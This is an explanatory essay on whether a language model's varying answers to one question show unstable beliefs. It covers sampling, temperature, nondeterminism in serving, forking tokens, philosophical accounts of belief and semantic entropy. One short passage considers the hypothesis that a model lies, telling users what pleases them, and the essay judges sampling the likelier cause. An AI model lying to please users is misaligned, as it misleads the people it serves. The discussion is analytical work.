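# Do varying answers show that a language model has unstable beliefs?

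## Why the same question gets different answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by writing a word or part of a word at a time, and it often writes a different answer when asked the same question in a new conversation. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, imagine asking a model "Who directed *Fight Club*?" 100 times. One model might name David Fincher, the correct answer, 95 times. Another might name Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times.

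A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can name three different directors even though nothing in the program has changed between attempts. If a person answered like the second model, most listeners would conclude that he was guessing or kept changing his mind. Researchers who test language models often describe them in similar terms, as more or less confident that something is true, and Keeling and Street argue that these researchers generally mean it literally. Taken literally, such descriptions make the varying answers look like evidence that the model's beliefs are unstable, or that it has none. But how much anyone can infer about belief from the variation depends on its cause, which is largely a question of engineering.

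### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given any text, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for likelier next tokens. Everything else the model does, including answering questions, comes from repeating this operation.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the calculation for readers outside the field. The program turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, called a vector. The network's layers then rework these vectors one after another, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the text reflects all the earlier text, including the first word of the question. The model compares this final vector with a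 stored vector for each token in the vocabulary by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The better the two vectors line up, the higher the token's score.

Scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service program with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. For simplicity, they treat each step as a single token. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Raising e to these powers gives about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

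Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that produce these scores. The model predicts the next token throughout a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters when a prediction is wrong. So the probabilities start out as estimates of which token comes next in a certain kind of writing. The probability of "David" after the question about *Fight Club* is an estimate about text, and treating it as a degree of belief about who directed the film requires a further argument.

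### The lottery

The same text, put through the same parameters with the same arithmetic, gives the same probabilities every time. Chance enters when the program picks one token, which it usually does by sampling, so that each token's chance of being picked equals its probability. In the customer-service example, imagine a line from 0 to 1. Looking up the order takes the stretch from 0 to 0.637, escalating the case takes the stretch from 0.637 to 0.839, and the other two steps share the rest. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.71, the program escalates the case, even though the model gave looking up the order about three times the probability.

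The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. Given "Who directed *Fight Club*?", it produces "David", and given the question followed by "David", it produces "Fincher". A single draw can therefore settle which director the answer names. If the program draws "Quentin" first, "Tarantino" becomes by far the most likely continuation. Long answers rarely repeat word for word because each draw changes the text that later draws depend on. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁹⁴ different sequences of just 20 tokens.

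The randomness is artificial. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. If two copies of a model start from the same text and the same seed, and their arithmetic agrees exactly, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Their texts are still identical after that token, so the next one matches too, and so on to the end of the answer. Answers from such a program vary only because it normally starts each conversation from a new seed.

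### Temperature

Most systems let their operators adjust the lottery with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax. If zᵢ is the score of token i, the token's probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp(x) means e to the power x and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores and so favours the leading token, while a higher one narrows them.

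Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Dividing the scores by the temperature, T, has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.49 and 0.09, so the first answer's probability rises to 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. At a temperature of 2, their square roots are 0.837 and 0.548, so the first answer's probability falls to 0.604. As the temperature approaches 0, the first answer's probability approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs treat that setting as a separate instruction to choose the most probable token every time.

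Someone who put this question to the model 100 times would thus get the first answer about 70 times at a temperature of 1, about 84 times at 0.5, about 60 times at 2 and all 100 times at 0, even though the model computed the same scores in each case. The answer distribution is the share of each answer when one question is asked many times in separate conversations under fixed settings. It depends on the temperature, which is set outside the model, as well as on the model itself, and this makes it harder to infer a degree of belief from the frequencies.

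A related setting, top-p, restricts the random draw to the most probable tokens. It keeps the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p, then rescales those probabilities so that they sum to 1. With p at 0.9, the customer-service program would keep its three most probable options, which total 0.981, and would never deny the request.

Users often have little control over these settings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a default temperature of 1.0 in its software library, so a developer who changes nothing gets randomly sampled answers. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature or top-p value that a user sends. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for that later model.

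### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

The same question often gets different answers even when random sampling is turned off. Anthropic warns in its documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that the accuracy of five commercial models at supposedly deterministic settings varied by up to 15% over ten runs.

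The explanation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and drop the rest. With room for three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, losing the 3.4. Because each addition may round, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the first step rounds away the 0.1. It returns 0.1 if the two large numbers cancel first. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer for every token.

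Horace He shows that races between the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) are not the main reason the order of addition changes from one occasion to the next. Many engineers had blamed GPUs because their cores work at the same time, and if each core added its share to the total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which finished first. But multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, and the calculation that turns text into scores hardly ever relies on such races.

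To use its hardware efficiently, a server groups requests from different users into batches of varying size and processes each batch together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up one request's sum from beginning to end. When the batch is small, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding, so the result for each request depends on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between users' requests. Experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) fit this account. Repeated runs agreed to the last binary digit as long as hardware, software and inputs stayed fixed, and adding other requests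 to the batch generally altered the output.

Besides traffic, stored results can affect an answer. Servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, and reusing them can group the sums differently from a fresh calculation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature 0, through 80 multi-step tasks. Without reuse, every token was the same on a second run in all ten configurations. With reuse, the output of a seven-billion-parameter model differed from its freshly calculated output in 37.4% of tasks when each parameter took up 16 bits of memory, and in 82.5% when the parameters were compressed to about four bits. Restoring the stored results to their earlier state made the runs repeat exactly, so the server behaved deterministically, but with an input that the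 user could not see.

Rounding errors of this size usually change nothing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times on the same questions while other questions shared the batch, and recorded how far the probabilities of the ten leading tokens moved at each step. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% by as much as 5%. The larger movements fell on tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. This is because of softmax, the function that turns the tokens' scores into probabilities. With two candidates, a small shift in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift, which is a quarter of the shift at p = 0.5 and about a hundredth of it at p = 0.99. Rounding therefore makes hardly any difference when one token is far more probable than the rest, but it can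 change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the top-ranked token.

The number format also matters. In most of the tests in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the most likely token fluctuated about six to eight times as much in BF16, a popular 16-bit format, as in FP16, which also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision.

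Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, suggest expressing all this leftover variation as a temperature. They run a reference model on their own machine at a series of known temperatures, count how often its answers match word for word, and find the temperature at which it varies as much as a commercial model does at a nominal temperature of 0. This gives a single number for the amount of noise, but the comparison is imperfect because rounding can change the order in which tokens rank, as Fu and colleagues point out, while temperature only stretches or compresses the gaps between them.

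### The Feynman experiment

He measured how much a near-tie can change the output. He gave Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. He got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, just before the text named Feynman's birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences appeared later, so the group of 992 must have split further.

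It would be a mistake to conclude that the model gave the two phrases probabilities of 0.992 and 0.008. At temperature 0 a token with a probability of 0.008 never wins against one with 0.992. The eight exceptions could arise only because the two candidates were so nearly level that rounding sometimes reversed them, and the count of 992 to 8 reflects the traffic on the server more than the model's leaning towards either phrase. Frequencies at temperature 0 therefore mean something quite different from frequencies at temperature 1. (Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true.)

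He then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 texts came out identical, which shows that changes in the order of the sums had caused the differences in this case. The experiment covers only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't show how common such splits are.

The remedy slows the model down, which is why most services go without it. For 1,000 short requests to a smaller model on a single GPU, He's first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one 42, against 26 for the standard software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a shared server, where one user's request for a repeatable answer moves everyone in the batch onto the slower kernels and cuts total output by 56%. Newer systems have reduced the slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*,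 measured the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, and built a system that needs only 1.04 to 1.17 times. The Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has used batch-invariant kernels from the start, and its developers call the overhead in generating text negligible. Variation at temperature 0 now persists mostly because providers choose speed over repeatable answers. This variation can still change the substance of an answer. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

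### How one token redirects a long answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often thousands of tokens long. They compute each token from the text so far, so an early difference can carry through to the conclusion. Researchers call a token at which the continuation could go several ways a forking token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) identifies these tokens by their entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates, and applies the term only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. At the other 80%, one candidate is more clearly the most likely, so random sampling makes less difference.

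The point where two answers diverge can look trivial. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) offers an illustration from a small model solving a word problem about a birthday party. The model wrote "There are 4 friends", followed it with a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. The word "invited" was also among its top three candidates to follow "friends". When the researchers changed the model's internal workings to weaken its general preference for common words and punctuation, it chose "invited", counted the host and reached the right answer. They did not get this result by resampling, but since "invited" was already a top candidate, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 could also have picked it.

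Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*. They took 500 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved on two to six of eight attempts, and stopped its reasoning at a point where the next token had high entropy. They then forced the model to continue from each token with a probability of at least 0.01, and let it finish 128 times per token. The rate of correct final answers differed between the best and worst tokens at the same point by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by at least 14.1 points in a tenth of the cases.

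The average token has a smaller effect than this, because the researchers picked problems of middling difficulty and points of high uncertainty, where a choice can matter most. Chance also inflates the gap. A success rate estimated from 128 attempts has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points, so the best and worst of several such estimates would probably differ even if the true rates were equal. Some of the difference must be real, though, because Yang and colleagues could use the model's internal state just after it took a token to predict, better than chance, which candidates would do well on held-out problems. A single uncertain choice of token seems to shift the chance of success by several percentage points. A long solution contains many such choices, and their effects can add up to a different answer.

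Answers can vary without the network exploring different lines of thought at random. Hydari and Iqbal stress that an ordinary network applies the same operations in the same order each time it computes scores. When two chains of reasoning differ, it is usually because random sampling or a rounding error produced a different token and the model continued from there. The same mechanism has larger consequences when a model acts as an agent, meaning that software carries out the steps it writes. A few different tokens can lead the agent to escalate a customer's case instead of looking up the order.

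### Three sources of variation

Two answers to the same question can differ because the model computed different probabilities, because words are drawn at random from those probabilities, or because of small variations in the computer's arithmetic. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters and the text it receives. That text may change without the user's knowledge, since many services add stored notes about the user or retrieved documents to the question. A company may also replace the model with a newer version. A proper comparison of answers therefore requires the same model and the same full text.

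A fixed seed or a temperature of 0 makes sampling repeatable but doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities. At temperature 0, a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.51 and its rival 0.49 will always produce the first, unless rounding differences change which is more probable. It will look as steady as a model that gives the first answer 0.99, so constant answers at that setting are poor evidence of a settled view. Making the rounding repeatable too requires batch-invariant kernels, or a machine that handles one request at a time and reuses no stored results. Sampling and rounding together produce decoding noise, which is variation that does not come from anything the model represents about the question.

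How much decoding noise varies the answers depends on the model's probabilities. The model that named Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times must have spread its probability over all three directors. If it had put 0.999 on Fincher, sampling at temperature 1 would have produced another name about once in 1,000 attempts.

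## The argument from varying answers to unstable belief

The model that names Fincher 40 times, Coppola 35 times and Tarantino 25 times seems to have no settled view about who directed *Fight Club*. An argument for that conclusion runs as follows:

1. Under the same conditions, the model gives different answers to the question.
2. The answers are rivals: they cannot all be true, or nobody could endorse them all.
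3. The answer distribution reflects what the model believes.
4. A system that stably believed something would assert it nearly every time someone asked.
5. All the answers come from a single believer.

Therefore the model has no stable belief on the matter.

By premise 4, a model that stably believed Fincher directed the film would name him nearly every time, but this model names him only 40 times in 100. The same reasoning rules out a stable belief that Coppola or Tarantino directed it. Premises 3 and 5 rule out two other explanations of the counts: that they come from something besides belief, and that they mix the answers of several believers, each with a stable belief.

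Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), who are open to the idea of machine minds, call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that language models have beliefs and desires in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They mainly mean that models behave differently when a user slightly rewords a prompt. The argument above concerns the simpler case where the prompt stays exactly the same.

### How plausible the premises are

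Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, because sampling makes answers vary at ordinary temperatures. It fails only when the model or the full text actually differed between answers.

Whether the answers conflict depends on the question. *Fight Club* had one director, so at most one of the three names is right. But a model that suggests "Biscuit" as a name for a dog and later suggests "Rex" has not contradicted itself. "Fincher" and "David Fincher made it" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. Advice is harder to classify. "Think about the cost" and "think about your health" may be competing recommendations or two parts of the same one.

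Premise 3 is more doubtful because the counts depend on the temperature. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite Keeling and Street's objection that settings the user controls distort any estimate of confidence based on repeated answers. A defender could reply that only the counts at a temperature of 1 matter, but would still have to explain why token probabilities measure belief in what the tokens mean.

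Premise 5 hardly needs stating for people, because each person is normally one believer. With a language model, the believer might be the trained network or an instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. If each instance is a separate believer, 100 answers are more like a poll of 100 people than one person's replies on 100 occasions.

### Three conclusions that sound alike

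"No stable belief" can mean that the model has no belief, that its belief changes from moment to moment, or that it has a steady but middling credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1). Suppose that a model is asked the same question in 100 conversations and answers "yes" in 60 and "no" in 40. It might have no belief and produce the two words as a biased coin produces heads and tails. It might believe "yes" in 60 of the conversations and "no" in the other 40. Or it might have a credence of 0.6 in all 100 and express it by answering "yes" 60% of the time. The counts are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from them which description is right.

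Other questions might help distinguish a steady credence, no belief and a changing belief. A model with a steady credence should report roughly the same probability and accept the same bets in every conversation, if the user asks before it commits to an answer. A model with no belief should give answers to different questions on the subject that don't fit together. If the belief changes between conversations, the answers within each one should be consistent, so a model that has just named Tarantino should also list *Fight Club* among his films. This last test is weak because the model may just be staying consistent with a name it picked at random.

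The idea of a changing belief also fits poorly with how a language model works. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two ways in which a model's beliefs could change over time. Training can adjust the parameters, or the model can take in new information during a conversation. Neither happens when someone asks the same model the same question in a series of new conversations. A person asked 100 times can remember earlier answers, get bored or reconsider, but the model starts from the same state each time, with no memory of earlier attempts. If anything like a belief does change, it changes after the model has randomly selected a word and added it to the text.

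A middling credence can be stable. Someone who thinks all day that there is a 60% chance of rain has a steady opinion, but she has no outright belief that it will rain, meaning that she doesn't simply take it to be true. Similarly, the model could have steady credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the three directors. The argument would then show at most that the model has no stable outright belief about any of them.

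### Three accounts of belief

Premise 4 links believing something to saying it, and how close that link is depends on what a belief is.

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and that plays the right part in producing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view. On this view, a belief is distinct from its assertion, so a wish to deceive or a slip of the tongue can make what someone says differ from what they believe.

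In a language model, the lottery comes between the internal state and the answer. Just before a model picks the first word of a direct answer, its internal vectors are the same in all 100 conversations, apart from rounding. If they contain a state that represents Fincher as the director, they contain it all 100 times, including the times when the lottery picks "Sofia". A representationalist therefore has little reason to accept premise 4 for sampled answers. The point is less clear for a model that reasons at length first, because the texts and the vectors have diverged by the time it names a director. A representationalist also cannot ignore behaviour altogether. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether representations that fail to guide behaviour reliably across different prompts can count as beliefs.

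Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. For Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Eric Schwitzgebel includes thoughts and feelings as well as actions. His example in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this tends to say so when it comes up, to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if she finds the fridge empty. The more of these tendencies a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say she believes it. No single tendency is necessary, including the tendency to say so. Premise 4 is therefore false as a strict rule, although repeatedly failing to assert something still counts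 against believing it.

Some failures to act on a belief don't count against having it. Schwitzgebel imagines Joe, who is so stingy that he won't admit to having beer. His silence is no evidence that he has forgotten the beer, because it has an obvious cause and he behaves as expected in other circumstances. Sampling could excuse a model's wrong answers in a similar way. If a model names Coppola only at a very high temperature, and otherwise treats *Fight Club* as Fincher's film, the temperature explains the error. This excuse is much weaker for a model that names Fincher only 40 times at a temperature of 1, because sampling at that temperature follows the probabilities the model already assigned.

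Schwitzgebel also describes people who neither quite believe something nor quite fail to believe it. In one example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. Schwitzgebel considers the suggestion that her belief changes with the situation, but asks what she believes while busy at work and not thinking about her son. He also rejects the idea that she has a credence of about 0.6, because she is sometimes quite confident that he smokes and sometimes quite confident that he doesn't, but never mildly unsure. He argues that once we have described all her tendencies, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

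One might say the same of a model whose answers vary, which would add a fourth verdict to the three above. But Geraldine's case better matches a model whose answer depends on how the user frames the question. Her attitude depends on her mood and her company, so someone who knew her well could predict it. When a model gives different answers in identical conversations, only the random numbers differ.

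Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system believes whatever would make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. On this view, varying answers count against a belief only if the belief no longer helps to predict them. If a model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* 95 times in 100, the belief that he directed it predicts the model's answers very well. That belief is a poor predictor for a model that names him only 40 times, and a set of credences, or degrees of belief, would predict its answers better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted much of the noisy output of the most capable models they tested.

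None of the three accounts supports premise 4 as it stands. A more defensible version is that a system with a stable outright belief will usually assert it when it answers sincerely and nothing interferes. The argument would then also need evidence that the answers were sincere and that sampling did not interfere.

### Four standards for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect everything that happens inside a model. They often use a probe, a small separate program that uses the model's internal vectors for a sentence to estimate whether the model represents it as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether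 such a representation is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly correct on settled matters where the model ought to be right. A probe can easily meet this standard by accident. Levinstein and Herrmann earlier tested a probe that was more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negative sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so it had probably not been detecting truth. A model that names three directors says many false things, but this standard applies to the probe's readings from inside the model, not to what the model says.

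Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the reading for "Paris is in France" is 0.9, the reading for its denial should be about 0.1, and a sentence should get the same reading when it is reworded. The standard covers only beliefs held at the same time, and Herrmann and Levinstein say explicitly that it places no constraint on how beliefs at different times relate. Naming Fincher in one conversation and Coppola in the next therefore does not by itself violate it. Credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the three directors would be coherent. A model would violate the standard if its readings changed with the wording of the question.

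Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Repeated answers to one question are not evidence for or against this. Marks and Tegmark found some weak evidence against uniformity, which is that the pattern that marks a sentence as true can differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

Use requires the model to draw on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

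Varying answers seem most relevant to this standard, because a belief that had no effect on the answers would fail it. But Herrmann and Levinstein allow a representation to meet the standard by affecting the probabilities from which the program draws. An internal state that raised Fincher's probability from 0.10 to 0.40 would meet it to some degree, even though the program would still pick someone else 60% of the time. Varying answers to an identical question therefore violate none of the four standards directly.

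Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to also require that beliefs be stable over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation. That requirement would not cover answers from separate conversations either. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reject the strategy of looking inside the model. They argue that methods for reading internal states are too fragile and that any claim about a model's beliefs must rest on behaviour. If they are right, varying answers matter more, but those answers are still one part of a much larger body of behaviour.

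### The case for model beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question in two. They first ask whether language models represent the world, and argue that the models meet the conditions set by the leading theories of representation. Their internal states carry information about the world, influence the output, support reasoning, and in some cases mirror the structure of what they represent. Training also selected these states for their usefulness, much as evolution selects traits.

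Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers used probes to determine from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner recount later experiments in which researchers altered the model's representation of a square, and the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. So the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

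A belief must guide action in pursuit of goals as well as represent the world. For evidence of this in language models, Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which divide large tasks into steps, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the current state of the code. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

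A sceptic can accept that a model has representations and still deny that they form a settled view of the world. Later studies suggest that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than on one consistent picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves list reasons for caution about agents: users supply their goals, each session starts afresh, and training and instructions can pull their behaviour in different directions.

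They offer two possible replies to the problem of instability. One is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which denies premise 5. They imagine a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next, and suggest that the chess player has no interest in poetry. This reply is less convincing when the prompts are identical. The 100 agents that answer the question about *Fight Club* all begin in the same state, so it is hard to see how their beliefs could differ before the lottery picks a word.

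The other reply is that the model has steady beliefs and goals, such as pleasing the user, but doesn't always say what it believes. Unstable answers would then be evidence of lying, and premise 3 would be false. Lying might explain why a model tells different users different things. But it doesn't explain why a model would name Fincher in one conversation and Coppola in another when the question, the user and the apparent reward for lying are all the same, whereas sampling does.

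### Shanahan's case against

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates the bare model, which only computes probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that uses it to hold a conversation. The bare model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Although the first continuation states a fact and the second belongs to a novel, the model has only computed which words are likely to follow in both cases. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is.

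Shanahan thinks that it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that a simple question-answering program has none in the full sense. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue the point with a friend. The program can do none of this, so it cannot check what it says against the world. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his point was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", not about a hidden fact. He suggests that the word is most naturally used in situations like one where someone checks whether a pot is full of water and then changes what they say or do.

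Shanahan's argument does not depend on varying answers. A simple program that replied "Burundi" every time would still have no beliefs in his full sense, and a more capable system might have them even if its answers sometimes varied. He uses none of the five premises to conclude that the model has no belief.

Millière and Buckner reply that sceptics often commit a "redescription fallacy" when they infer from a model's training in next-token prediction that it can only predict tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans for reproducing rather than for believing the truth, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so was useful. A network could likewise come to represent the truth because this helps it predict text, and Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn about a game in this way.

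This reply is strong against the claim that a bare model cannot be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't show that the model can check its answers. Shanahan himself thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to process images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. Coding agents already test their work and revise it when a test fails, so his verdict on simple chatbots doesn't apply to them unchanged. It fits best when a model answers from memory, such as when it names a film's director without looking it up.

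Scepticism about belief is also separate from scepticism about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs. Many accounts of belief do not mention consciousness, but Schwitzgebel's does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on his account, a system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer, however consistent its answers.

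### Saying something without believing it

The argument also assumes that the model's answers are assertions. To assert something is to present yourself as believing it, or at least as having grounds for it. This is why it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The absurdity disappears when a pupil reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, because she said the words without vouching for them.

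In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognise the difference between asserting and reciting. They built sentences of this kind from 200 statements and asked whether what the speaker said made sense. When the speaker was reading the statement aloud instead of asserting it, the share of "yes" answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 points for models that did not. For ordinary, coherent sentences, the rises were 6 and 15 points. The models evidently recognise the difference when they judge other speakers, though their written reasoning suggests that they mostly applied a remembered rule about the paradox instead of working out the speaker's state of mind. These results do not show whether a model vouches for its own words when it writes "Sofia Coppola".

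Guessing is another way to give an answer without believing it. A quiz contestant who has to name someone might say "Coppola" today and "Tarantino" tomorrow without believing either, so the change in his answer isn't a change in belief. If he were allowed to say "I don't know", he might say it every time. Some of the variation in a model's answers could likewise come from questions that call for a name when the model has no good candidate.

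Even sincere assertion doesn't guarantee belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but tend to act as if they were not. He treats them as further cases in between believing and not believing. If he is right, even sincere and perfectly consistent answers could leave open whether the speaker believes them.

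### Why constant answers prove nothing either

Premise 4 does not imply that a model has a stable belief if it always gives the same answer. Even if every stable believer answered consistently, things without stable beliefs might do so too. For example, a printed sign has no beliefs but gives the same information to everyone who reads it.

At temperature 0, even an untrained network with random parameters would produce the same gibberish every time it was given the same prompt, apart from differences caused by rounding. Consistent answers at that setting therefore don't show that a model has stable beliefs.

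A network performs exactly the same computation before the first word of its answer whether the temperature is 1 or 0. If varying answers showed that a model lacked a stable belief, and constant answers showed that it had one, an engineer could give the model a stable belief about *Fight Club* by changing the temperature from 1 to 0, and remove it by changing the temperature back, without altering that computation.

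Someone who attributes beliefs to the whole system, including the sampling program, could accept part of this result, because that system does have a firmer tendency to say "Fincher" at temperature 0. But it would have an equally firm tendency to give any other answer that ranked first, true or false, so the tendency is poor evidence that the system takes the answer to be true.

A stable belief persists when the wording, the available information or the pressure on the believer changes. Asking an identical question 100 times changes none of these, so a model that names Fincher every time may still switch to Coppola as soon as a user objects.

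## Different words or different claims

The second premise of the argument is that the differing answers are incompatible. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on detecting invented answers, relies on the same idea when it treats incompatible answers to one factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. But answers can differ without being incompatible.

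Some answers differ only in wording, and others are equally acceptable replies to an open question, such as two suggestions for a dog's name. The premise is true only of contradictory answers, so variation in a model's answers is not enough to support the argument.

### How semantic entropy works

Entropy measures how evenly a sample spreads over different answers. If answer i makes up a share pᵢ of the sample, the entropy is

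H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same, and ln n when n different answers are equally common. If a program applies this formula to the exact text of the answers, it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. A model that always gives the same answer in slightly different words then gets a high score.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, apply the formula to meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

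1. Sample several answers to the question, changing only the random seed. The main experiments used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the sample.

Another language model checks whether one answer entails another. It needs the question as well as the answers, because an answer like "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

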